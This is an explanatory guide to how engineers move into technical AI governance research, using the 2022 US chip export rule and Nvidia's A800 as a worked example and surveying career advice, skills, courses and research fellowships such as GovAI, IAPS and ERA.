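# Training programmes for engineers moving into technical AI governance research

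## What technical AI governance is and how engineers enter it

AI governance is the processes and structures that governments, companies and other bodies use to make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. Technical AI governance is the part that provides analysis and tools from engineering, mathematics and the sciences to help people design, carry out and enforce those decisions. Typical work includes testing what models can do, tracking the chips used to train them, and checking that companies follow rules. A small group of organisations now helps engineers enter the field through career advice, short courses and full-time research fellowships.

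Both definitions follow *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues. According to the survey, technical work can show that a problem needs attention, for instance by tracking progress in video generation to forecast deepfakes. It can inform a choice between policies, such as whether to make developers register their models or disclose facts about them. It can also make a rule enforceable. For example, better methods for testing a model without access to its internals would let independent auditors check safety requirements.

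The survey leaves out work that directly makes AI systems safer or more capable. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety research, while designing the test a regulator uses to check those refusals is technical governance. The two fields partly overlap and use many of the same skills.

Reuel and colleagues sort the field into six capacities, meaning abilities that help people understand and shape AI.

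| Capacity | What it means | An example task |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Work out which chip specifications matter most for training AI models |
| Access | Letting outsiders study systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Let researchers examine a training dataset without exposing personal data in it |
| Verification | Checking claims about how a system was made and how it behaves | Confirm where a chip is after its sale |
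| Security | Protecting parts of AI systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use | Stop intruders copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and legal requirements into technical procedures or standards | Turn a legal duty to test models into a defined procedure with a pass mark |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Studying how AI development, its uses and its effects are changing | Map the supply chain for AI chips |

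The survey is cautious about how far technical AI governance can go. Many of the tools are hypothetical, and the survey does not claim that anyone can build them. Wide access to a model can conflict with keeping it secure. Hardware that lets a regulator watch the largest AI projects could also let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. Policymakers sometimes commit to a technical remedy before anyone knows that it works. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives the example of watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI-generated content.

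### A worked example: the chip rule of October 2022

In late August 2022, the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the US Commerce Department had restricted exports of their advanced AI chips. Early reports assumed that the restrictions covered only those two companies and their current products, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A general rule followed on 7 October and set a performance threshold for every seller.

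The text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, known as BIS, is the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Under the rule a seller needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two limits at once:

- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, to and from other chips (not counting ordinary working memory);
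- a processing score of 4,800 or more, where the score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, roughly the size of the numbers it handles.

A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800 and just reaches the processing limit.

Nvidia's A100, a leading data-centre chip of the time, reached both. Its data sheet, from NVIDIA (2021), gives 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. (The data sheet also advertises twice that speed for a shortcut that skips zeros, but the rule ignores the shortcut.)

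On 7 November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800 as a substitute. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, compared a Chinese distributor's specifications for the A800 with those of the A100 and found that the A800 had a lower transfer rate, 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had not changed the processing power, as Gregory Allen of CSIS later told a committee of the US House of Representatives.

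| | Limit in the 2022 rule | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 4,800 or more | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | 600 or more | 600 | 400 |
| Licence needed for China under these limits | If the chip reaches both | Yes | No |

### What a hardware engineer could have seen

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, without a public draft. Such rules take legal effect first and are open to comment afterwards, in this case until 12 December 2022. The chip limits took effect on 21 October, two weeks after the text appeared. Outside engineers could have spotted the gap in those two weeks, but only officials and the technical advisory committees through which BIS consults industry could have spotted it earlier.

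The gap is fairly plain in the rule's text. The rule covered only chips that met both limits, so falling below either one was enough to exempt a chip. The transfer limit equalled the A100's advertised rate, so any reduction would do. The rule also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software setting that the customer could reverse would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia addressed this by telling Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit.

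An engineer's knowledge would have helped most with timing. In his written testimony, *DeepSeek*, Allen (2025) reports from government sources that officials expected a chip tailored to the Chinese market to take the usual several years to develop, and that Chinese buyers would have to use the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, in the meantime. But Nvidia designs its chips with spare parts and built-in fuses so that it can work around manufacturing defects. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections, and had a legal product almost at once.

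It is harder to say how much the slower connection mattered. An industry analyst told Lee that it was a clear downgrade for data centres where thousands of chips work together, but software could make up for some of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on the H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China from its next chip, the H100. Many of DeepSeek's design choices suit chips with limited connection speed. Allen takes this as strong evidence that H800s alone could train a model of V3's quality, though not as proof that DeepSeek used nothing else.

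Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem internally by December 2022, but the fix didn't come until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, though that figure covers all its products, not just the modified chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying of companies that redesign a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day", although controlling the A800 had taken a year.

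The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the transfer rate in its revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip now fell under the strictest controls if it had a processing score of at least 4,800, as the A800 did, or a score of at least 1,600 combined with a high "performance density" (processing power relative to chip area). Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. The lower limits risked covering hardware that has little to do with large AI models, so BIS exempted chips that score under 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

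### What the engineer would still need to know

An engineer who spots the gap still has to get an agency to close it. Several companies and trade groups asked, in effect, why BIS had not published a draft and let the industry find the gaps. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts, and that its governing statute allows it to impose controls without first proposing them. Advice on a rule like this has to reach the agency before publication, through officials or an advisory committee, or else wait for the next revision.

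Comments submitted after publication slowly had an effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on 78 topics. Some objected, as an engineer might, that the processing score counted "operations", a term the rule did not define and the industry uses inconsistently. BIS agreed and rewrote the calculation with one of its advisory committees. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, its press release for the 2023 package, also lists public comments among the reasons for dropping the transfer rate. Technical staff at research organisations now write such comments as part of their job. The page for the *Technical Governance Team* at MIRI, a nonprofit research institute, lists a response to a later BIS proposal on reporting requirements for AI developers.

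The engineer would also need to know the legal effect of a limit. A company that wants to export a chip over the limit must apply for a licence, which BIS in most cases presumes it will deny. The rule's reach depends on who counts as a Chinese buyer, and by 2023 BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* notes that remote use was still a problem in January 2026, when the House voted 369–22 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips through the cloud.

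Enforcement is also a problem. Allen describes large smuggling operations under way by early 2024 and a bureau with far too little money and too few skilled staff to stop them. In one case, smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Improving the performance formula would not prevent this, but a reliable way to verify a chip's location might.

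A change of policy can also undo a well-drafted limit. In August 2025 the Trump administration reversed its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Export controls had by then become "bargaining chips" in trade negotiations, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The argument has since moved to a stronger chip, the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Engineers can supply such estimates, but whether to allow the exports is a political decision.

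### Advice, courses and fellowships

Most engineers who consider this work have some of the technical knowledge in the chip example but little of the rest. They can get three kinds of help, which differ mainly in how much time they take.

Career advice helps an engineer decide whether to enter the field and which roles to aim for. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, offers written reviews and one-to-one conversations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs Emerging Tech Policy, a free website on policy careers.

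A course teaches the field's main ideas and debates in a few days, or over a longer period alongside a job. BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course, for example, takes six days full time.

A research fellowship pays someone to work full time on a supervised project for about two to three months. Fellows can test their fit for research and leave with work to show employers. Organisations that run these fellowships include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and ERA in Cambridge. ERA's ten-week programme has a separate track for technical governance.

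Not everyone has to go through these stages in order. Engineers who already have the relevant expertise can apply directly for jobs, and 80,000 Hours refers them to its job board.

### How the path came to be recognised

In early September 2022, a writer using the name Mau posted an essay online titled *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*. Mau complained that people who wanted to improve the course of AI saw only two options, technical safety research and non-technical policy work. Mau described other jobs, including designing hardware that could make AI agreements enforceable, securing models against theft, forecasting AI progress and writing technical standards. Mau also warned that few of these jobs had a streamlined career pipeline. BlueDot's blog carries a version of the essay credited to the AI Safety Fundamentals team.

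The field was tiny. Mau cited one expert's estimate that the equivalent of 8 to 15 people worked on it full time with a focus on large-scale risks. An April 2023 update in the BlueDot version gave an estimate of 18 to 25 and attributed the growth largely to hiring at two organisations, ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models, and Epoch, which forecasts AI development. In some specialities, including hardware engineering, the number was still in single figures. All these figures are informed guesses, and nobody had done a count.

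Early readers of the essay liked the idea but saw ways it could go wrong. One, a software engineer who had already moved into AI policy, objected that it described tools without asking who would use them, and urged engineers to ask that of anyone they built for. Another recalled that during the nuclear test-ban treaty negotiations, engineers pursued a more perfect monitoring system than the parties needed, which delayed the talks and helped the treaty's opponents argue that its guarantees were too weak.

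Academic recognition followed in 2024. In June, *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* called on machine-learning researchers to work more closely with governing institutions. The survey by Reuel and colleagues appeared the next month and included a guide that matches open problems to readers' backgrounds. For example, the guide suggests that hardware engineers study which chip specifications matter for AI, and the survey uses the A800 chip to show why that question needs work.

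By 2026, 80,000 Hours had published a separate career review of technical governance and rated the path "recommended". The review opens with the October 2022 US chip export rule and the chip Nvidia designed to stay below the rule's limits.

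## Which engineering backgrounds transfer, according to career advisers

80,000 Hours gives the most detailed advice on who can make this move, in its review of technical governance. The jobs range from research to ordinary policy work, and nearly all of them call for four things:

- comfort with numbers, data and technical reasoning;
- enough knowledge of modern AI to follow a machine-learning paper, though not to train a leading model;
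- programming, preferably in machine learning, picked up in a job, on a degree course or alone;
- the ability to explain a technical point to a non-specialist, such as a senator's aide.

People with deep skills in another relevant area can manage with less programming. For many roles, explaining things clearly matters more than being at the research frontier, because most decision-makers are generalists. *Techies Wanted*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a second-hand account of an influential policymaker who came to favour limits on releasing some models openly after learning that fine-tuning a model takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, which can remove its safeguards. Most machine-learning engineers could have told the policymaker how little computing power it takes.

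Formal requirements can be modest. 80,000 Hours finds that even a bachelor's degree in computer science, or a master's in machine learning, often counts for a lot in Washington. Its review adds no new evidence about degrees to its March 2024 newsletter piece, *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, which made the same point based on what experts working there said. *Techies Wanted* sets a similar standard for think tanks, where a computer science degree with a couple of AI classes, or a couple of years at a machine-learning startup, will probably be enough.

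Research is harder to enter. Designing a new way to audit a model, for example, requires many of the same skills as AI safety research. Policy jobs require less technical depth, but political and bureaucratic skills matter just as much. Most jobs in the US executive branch require citizenship and many require a security clearance, according to *Techies Wanted*, while most think-tank jobs require neither.

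All this advice rests on conversations with experts and the advisers' own judgement. 80,000 Hours does not report how many engineers followed its advice or what became of them, so readers cannot tell how often a bachelor's degree was enough. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funds GovAI, an employer whose openings 80,000 Hours has recommended to readers. The advice may still be right despite this shared funding.

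### What the move costs

The move usually means a pay cut. AI companies pay technical staff much more than think tanks or governments do, and the gap widens with seniority. Jobs that depend on government funding, political appointments or short contracts are also less secure. Some roles involve less engineering than their titles suggest, and people in them spend more time writing and talking about technology than building it. In the executive branch, much of an employee's work may have nothing to do with the risks from AI.

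Security engineers may not have to take the pay cut. Even nonprofits and small companies can match salaries elsewhere in security, according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI security*. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a security engineering job in San Francisco at $214,000 to $280,000 with Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. But the job was to protect the organisation's own research, so the salary is a poor guide to pay in policy work.

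### Where each background fits

The table combines the matches that 80,000 Hours and *Techies Wanted* suggest.

| Background | Governance problem | Typical employers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research; AI companies; government AI institutes |
| Chips and electrical engineering | Setting limits on chips and checking where they go | Think tanks such as RAND and CSET; the Bureau of Industry and Security; chip and cloud companies |
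| Information security | Protecting models from theft; making checks hard to cheat | AI companies; the UK AI Security Institute; RAND; IAPS |
| Data analysis and forecasting | Estimating how fast AI is advancing | Epoch AI; GovAI; think tanks |

### Machine-learning engineers

The closest fit for these engineers is model evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Experience with fine-tuning, prompting and building software around language models carries over directly. Experimental design may be new to them. An evaluator has to turn a vague worry, such as whether a model could speed up AI research, into meaningful tasks and a meaningful score. Some tests also require knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Engineers who run tests inside an AI company also face the risk that the company may use the results mainly to look responsible.

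Job advertisements give a rough idea of who hires software engineers. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Żurek (2026) counted the skills attached to AI safety and security posts on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Software engineering was a main skill in 39% of posts at large AI companies, 33% at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and 12% at other public institutions. An engineer who wants to keep writing software in government therefore has few employers to choose from, at least on that board. Nearly half of all software engineering posts also called for research skills.

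### Chip and electrical engineers

Hardware engineers can work on compute governance, governing AI through the chips and data centres used to train and run it. The main guide for them is 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, wrote it as a contractor, according to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. He knows compute governance work first-hand, and also has a professional interest in the field's growth.

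Knowledge of chip design, hardware security, semiconductor manufacturing and distributed computing carries over to AI governance research. An engineer might map the chip supply chain, forecast how fast chips will become more cost-effective, or prototype a chip with a new security feature. Engineers would need to learn policy research skills, such as interviewing experts and writing briefs for officials. Grunewald thinks the hardware knowledge is harder to acquire, since it takes some years of study or work.

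The number of openings is less certain. In mid-2023, Grunewald estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 20 people worked full time on compute governance with a focus on existential risk, plus 3 to 12 on hardware-based forecasts of AI progress. Researchers told him that the need for hardware experts was strong, but it was unclear whether the field could use many more or only a few. He also could not tell whether the US government would hire them directly. By 2026, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours expected many new hardware-focused regulatory jobs within a few years. Engineers who are unsure can stay in industry for now and offer to answer governance researchers' questions.

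Grunewald also warns that this work can do harm. Restricting a country's access to chips could raise international tension, and an engineer who joins a chip company to gain experience may speed up AI development. The high pay can make it hard to leave.

### Security engineers

Security engineers need the least retraining. 80,000 Hours advises those with experience to apply for jobs right away. In its view, they can learn the necessary AI concepts on their own or at work, while an AI specialist would need much longer to learn to think like an attacker. People without security experience have a harder time and do best to build expertise quickly in one narrow area.

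Besides protecting models from theft, security engineers can help verify that companies and states follow AI rules. For example, a chip could use a secret cryptographic key to sign messages that prove its identity and location to a registry. Engineers would have to ensure that the chip's owner cannot extract the key or forge the signature, and that the packaging reveals any tampering. The owner may be a national government with a strong reason to cheat. Lucid Computing, a company with posts in San Francisco and London, has advertised on the *Opportunities Board* for engineers to build broadly similar systems.

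80,000 Hours finds that demand is most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. In Żurek's count, information security was a main skill in 49% of posts at AI companies, more than any other skill. Many of those jobs involve defending the company's own systems, so the figure overstates the demand for governance work. Newcomers are likely to get little supervision, since many AI safety organisations have few staff with security experience. The field's methods are still unsettled, and a tool that takes months to build may never be used much.

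### Forecasters, scientists and mathematicians

Officials need to know how quickly AI is improving and how soon a rule will go out of date. Statistics and computer science are good preparation for answering these questions, but forecasters must also draw on economics and geopolitics. Epoch AI specialises in this work.

The data route looks like the narrowest of the four. Data skills appear in only 83 of the 3,654 posts, or 2.3%, and Żurek concludes that the field probably does not need to recruit data specialists. The count may miss some forecasters, because the job board could have labelled their posts as research.

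80,000 Hours regards physics and mathematics as good general foundations for the field. Mathematicians can also specialise in cryptography or formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. Biologists have knowledge that most engineers lack. A virologist, for example, could help judge whether a model would really help someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

### How much policy an engineer has to learn

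*Techies Wanted* says that most of the roles it covers do not require an extensive political background or unusually good social skills. Employers have been more demanding. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. For governance roles, they thought candidates mainly lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how regulations are made. Reading can teach only some of this, because much of it is unwritten, such as when to raise an idea and how to work with both parties. Few of the interviews concerned governance, so the evidence is thin, but it comes from people who make hiring decisions.

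80,000 Hours got a more moderate answer when it surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. According to its *Survey results* (2025), one to three years of policy experience is plenty for a policy role. That experience can include legal work, contributing to public consultations and reading legislation closely. *Techies Wanted* mostly describes the minimum for getting in, while the surveyed leaders describe what applicants tend to lack. An engineer with no political experience can probably get an interview at a think tank, but will compete with people who have some.

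### What AI coding tools change

Ten years ago 80,000 Hours told many of its readers to learn to code, but its advice is now less definite. Its *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* cites signs that companies are hiring fewer of the most junior software engineers, while senior employment and average wages have risen. 80,000 Hours expects employers to put more value on choosing the right problem, writing clear instructions for AI agents and catching the agents' mistakes. It also expects knowledge of AI hardware and cybersecurity to become more valuable.

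Some of the people MATS interviewed had already seen a similar change in their teams. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and have to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

Most of these interviewees worked on technical safety, so the forecast applies best to governance jobs that involve building things, such as model evaluation. In those jobs, an engineer's judgement about what to test and whether to trust the result will probably matter more than coding speed. Advisory jobs in Washington may change less, since they never depended much on programming.

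### Whether technical people are scarce

80,000 Hours says technical governance has "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them", but doesn't give a number for either.

In late April 2026, Weronika Żurek collected the posts and documents she could find from the previous three years on hiring in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reports a strong supply of junior technical researchers, with 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. It also reports shortages of senior researchers who can mentor the junior ones, experienced operations staff and grantmakers.

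For comparison, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 posts over three years, or about 1,200 a year, at every level of seniority. That would mean roughly two fellowship graduates for each advertised job. The ratio is crude, because many jobs never reach the board and some graduates are not looking for work. Posts also rose from an average of 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025).

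Both claims can be true, because they concern different people. A surplus of junior safety researchers does little to help a regulator that needs an engineer who understands export law. Żurek partly supports 80,000 Hours, citing unpublished data that point to a high need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. She also found that at least a few of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships had admitted fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

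Żurek is less sure about governance than about any other part of her review, because almost no current information is public about the field's hiring needs. She had worked in AI safety for only four months when she wrote it, and she warns that she relies heavily on material from MATS and from grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.

Other evidence suggests that employers are not short of people with only technical skill. When 80,000 Hours asked 38 AI safety leaders whom they struggled to hire, the answers included chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI, but not engineers. But the survey covered AI safety as a whole, so it could have missed an engineer shortage confined to policy organisations.

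Employers also want experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and most of the other titles gave no sign of seniority. Requirements on the job board seemed lower in early 2025, when most posts were for people with one to nine years of experience. Even so, hiring managers said in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently.

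An organisation can turn away many applicants and still be short of qualified ones. The claim that qualified applicants are scarce is most convincing for engineers with several years in security or hardware, and for those who also know how government works. A recent graduate whose main skill is machine learning can expect much more competition.

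## What the courses and fellowships offer and whom they admit

The table gives the terms of the BlueDot course and the main research fellowships. It draws on BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance*, ERA's *About the Fellowship*, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

| Programme | Length and place | Pay | Tracks | Entry requirements |
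|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot course | About 40 hours online, over six days or six weeks | None, but the course is free | One | No technical qualification or earlier course; some familiarity with AI helps |
| ERA | Ten weeks in Cambridge | £10,000, plus travel and meals during working hours | Technical AI Safety; AI Governance; Technical AI Governance | Aged 18 or over |
| GovAI, London | Three months | £12,000, plus travel | Research; Applied | No set degree or experience |
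| GovAI, Washington | Three months | $21,000, plus travel | Research only | Right to work in the US |
| IAPS | Two weeks in Washington, then ten weeks there, in London or remotely | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Research; Applied | No technical or policy experience; right to work in the US for those who stay in Washington |

ERA and GovAI's London fellowship both pay £1,000 a week, and ERA fellows find their own housing in Cambridge. GovAI and IAPS each pay an ordinary fellow in Washington $21,000. ERA and GovAI can sponsor British visas. IAPS doesn't sponsor visas, but its fellows can work remotely from many countries.

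By early December 2026, all the full-time fellowships had closed applications for their next rounds. The last deadline was 22 November, for GovAI's summer 2027 fellowships in London and Washington.

### The BlueDot course

BlueDot's course has six units. Each combines four to five hours of reading and exercises with a two-hour small-group discussion led by someone who works in AI governance. The course covers the policies and institutions that shape the most advanced AI systems, with many American examples and some from Britain, the EU and China. Participants have to write, defend their views and revise them, and they leave with a plan for their next step.

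BlueDot lists engineers curious about governance among its target audience. The course could give them some of the policy knowledge employers look for, but it offers no government experience or research placement.

### How a fellow's project takes shape

Fellows on GovAI's Research Track choose their own topics, and GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a research proposal with their supervisor's advice. In the winter 2027 round, which runs from 18 January to 9 April, that leaves ten weeks for research and writing.

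Research managers help fellows decide what to produce and for whom. Fellows give each other feedback at work-in-progress meetings and also attend weekly seminars and question sessions with experts. The finished work can be a report, a white paper, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, one recent winter fellow, a British diplomat who had once built neural networks at a NASA research centre, studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI.

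This freedom suits an engineer who arrives with a research question, such as how companies might design around a new chip limit. Other fellows have two weeks to find a question. GovAI selects partly for the ability to judge which research directions matter and which are feasible.

IAPS usually places fellows in work that a mentor has already begun. It asks selected fellows which projects and mentors they prefer, then looks for a match, and the mentor makes the final decision. Only a few fellows in each cohort pursue an independent proposal. During the two weeks in Washington, fellows meet their mentors, take training on AI systems and policy, and attend roundtables and briefings. For the remaining ten weeks, they meet weekly with their mentor and with an IAPS coach.

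A fellow on IAPS's Research Track still narrows the question with the supervisor and does most of the analysis and writing. IAPS reported that in the first cohort, in 2024, a former software engineer developed a framework for auditing how AI systems are used while respecting users' privacy, and a computer science student studied how far world powers can monitor each other's AI development. An engineer who joins an existing project is probably more likely to work on something policymakers want, but has less say over what it is.

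ERA settles projects after admission. Its research managers learn what each new fellow wants to study and find a mentor with the right expertise, who gives feedback in a weekly hour-long call. Fellows present their research at a symposium and submit a written output. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this can be a policy brief, a technical report, or code with documentation and model tests. Neither GovAI nor IAPS lists code among the usual products of its research track, so ERA looks like the easiest fit for an engineer who wants to build something.

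ERA's Technical AI Governance track covers computing power, auditing, monitoring, technical standards and ways to verify claims through hardware. A fellow might study how a regulator could identify models that cross a risk threshold, or how a cloud company could confirm a customer's claims without exposing private data.

Three months is short for research, and more than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. ERA offers its strongest fellows funded positions of six months or more.

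### The applied tracks

GovAI began its Applied Track in summer 2026 because AI governance organisations were short of operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who deal with policymakers. Partner organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute propose the fellows' projects. Past fellows have organised events and written policy memos, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

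Despite its name, GovAI's Applied Track involves little engineering, though one past project, building internal software and automating an organisation's routine work, would suit a software engineer. The Research Track is a better fit for engineers who want to advise policymakers on technical questions, since GovAI's researchers present their own findings to policymakers. IAPS's Applied Track is similar to GovAI's, and its fellows have run policy workshops and helped to assess grant applications.

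### What the programmes teach

None of these programmes aims to teach engineering. BlueDot relies on reading and discussion, and GovAI's seminars are about AI governance. IAPS gives some training on AI systems, but the training is for participants who are not expected to have technical expertise.

ERA offers the most technical content. During its eight-week programme in 2025, it hosted more than 30 speakers, 15 workshops and a two-day London conference on technical AI governance. Its mentors can advise on specialised technical problems, but a fellow with ten weeks to finish a project will mostly use skills they already have. Someone who wants to work on chip security, for example, should learn the basics before applying.

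The fellowships mainly add practice in writing for policymakers, regular criticism of drafts and introductions to possible employers. IAPS gives the most direct contact with Washington, and even its remote fellows spend the first two weeks there. GovAI expects applicants to write clearly and reason well from the start, or to show signs that they can learn to. IAPS treats research and writing skills as a strong advantage but does not require them, because some of its placements involve neither.

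MIRI's fellowship was more specialised and assumed more knowledge. It lasted eight weeks, paid $1,200 a week and was remote except for an opening week in Berkeley (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, *Announcing*). Fellows could choose from a list of projects set by MIRI's technical governance team. One was to find hardware signals that reveal whether monitored chips are training a model, even when the operator tries to hide it. Another was to test the common assumption that today's AI chips are too insecure for remote checks of compliance with an international agreement.

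MIRI ran the fellowship in summer 2026 and has no plans to repeat it soon. One of the main aims was to find full-time staff for the team, so the fellowship partly served as a long job interview. It was also tied to MIRI's own agenda. Several projects concerned an international halt to AI development, and the team wanted applicants who cared deeply about existential risk. In MIRI's experience, promising researchers have already spent a lot of time learning about the field before they start a fellowship.

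### How selection works

GovAI's process has three rounds:

1. Candidates submit a written application. Those who pass the first check take an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes.
2. Successful candidates do a paid work test, a sample task completed remotely.
3. Finalists have a remote interview, and GovAI checks their references.

The application deadline for GovAI's winter 2027 Applied Track was 12 July 2026, about six months before the fellowship starts in January. GovAI scheduled the work test for August, interviews for September and final decisions for October.

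IAPS asks for a written application, then a written task and a short pre-recorded interview, and finally a live interview. It looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. Experience in policy or government, especially in the United States, is a strong advantage.

Applicants to ERA answer short essay questions, which take about two hours, and there is no separate work test. Roughly the top 20% get a first interview, followed by a shorter second interview and reference checks. ERA looks at how applicants reason and whether they admit what they do not know, and gives less weight to credentials. In its call for the winter 2027 round, ERA encouraged people to apply early because it would make offers as soon as it found suitable candidates.

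None of the three lists a coding test, although the work tests could include technical tasks. Engineers should expect to be assessed mostly on their writing and reasoning.

### How many people get in

GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024, and hosted 81 fellows, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The number of fellows rose by 125%, which implies that GovAI hosted 36 in 2024. Applications per place therefore fell from about 269 to about 222.

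In the same report's opening note, GovAI's executive director, Ben Garfinkel, gives a lower figure of 74 participants, which would mean about 243 applications for each place. The report does not explain the difference. GovAI planned for around 100 fellows in 2026 and called this an increase of nearly 25%, which fits 81 participants better than 74.

These ratios are only a rough guide to an engineer's chances. GovAI counts applications, so a person who applied twice may appear twice, and some of the 2025 applications were probably for places in 2026. A hardware engineer with ten years' experience may also have much better odds than a recent graduate, but GovAI doesn't break the totals down by background.

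The other fellowships are smaller. IAPS plans to take up to 45 people in spring 2027, compared with 28 on its 2026 roster and 12 in 2024. ERA plans to take 30 to 35 in winter 2027, and each of its three tracks usually has 8 to 12 people. Only one of those tracks is devoted to technical governance, so ERA has about ten places per round for it.

### Who gets in

ERA and IAPS publish short biographies of their fellows. The table counts fellows whose biographies mention a job as an engineer or a degree, finished or in progress, in computing, AI or engineering. The ERA figures cover only the technical governance track and come from *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*.

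| Cohort | Fellows | Engineers and computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| ERA technical governance, summer 2025 | 9 | 6 |
| ERA technical governance, winter 2026 | 10 | 3 |
| ERA technical governance, summer 2026 | 8 | 6 |
| IAPS, 2026 | 28 | 9 |

Across the three ERA cohorts, 15 of 27 fellows had such a background. A few cases are borderline, such as a computational linguist not included in the 15. The track also admits people with no engineering training. The winter 2026 cohort included a former quantitative trader and a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff with a theology degree.

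Many of the engineers are early in their careers. Of the six in ERA's summer 2026 cohort, three were still students, and only one mentions engineering work in industry. The summer 2025 cohort was more experienced. Four of its nine members had worked at ASML, Google or Meta. At IAPS, three of the 28 fellows had clearly worked as engineers: one at Intel, one at a software start-up and one on national security satellites. Only one of the ten senior fellows, a Marine Corps pilot, lists an engineering degree. Most of the others came from government, the armed forces or universities.

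Employers say they most want experienced people, yet few experienced engineers appear on these rosters. They may not apply, perhaps because of the pay, or the programmes may turn them down. The rosters include only people who were admitted, so they don't show which explanation is right.

In summer 2026, one fellow, a computer architect who had worked at Meta, studied how to detect training that stops a model from refusing requests. Another, a computer science and mathematics undergraduate, studied whether reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding good results, makes it cheaper to spread training across many sites. If it does, inspectors who watch only the largest data centres could miss some training. A third, a lawyer, worked on how AI companies should decide which risks are acceptable under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

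Only two of the eight projects dealt directly with computing hardware or how training is distributed. At least three tested or measured how models behave and would have fitted ERA's safety track just as well. The lists give titles and backgrounds, which show the range of topics but are little guide to the quality of the research.

### One engineer's path

Severin Field published work connected with all three of his fellowships, so his record is unusually complete. According to ERA's *Our Fellows*, he had a physics degree and had worked at Intel as an AI frameworks engineer when he joined ERA's technical governance track in 2024.

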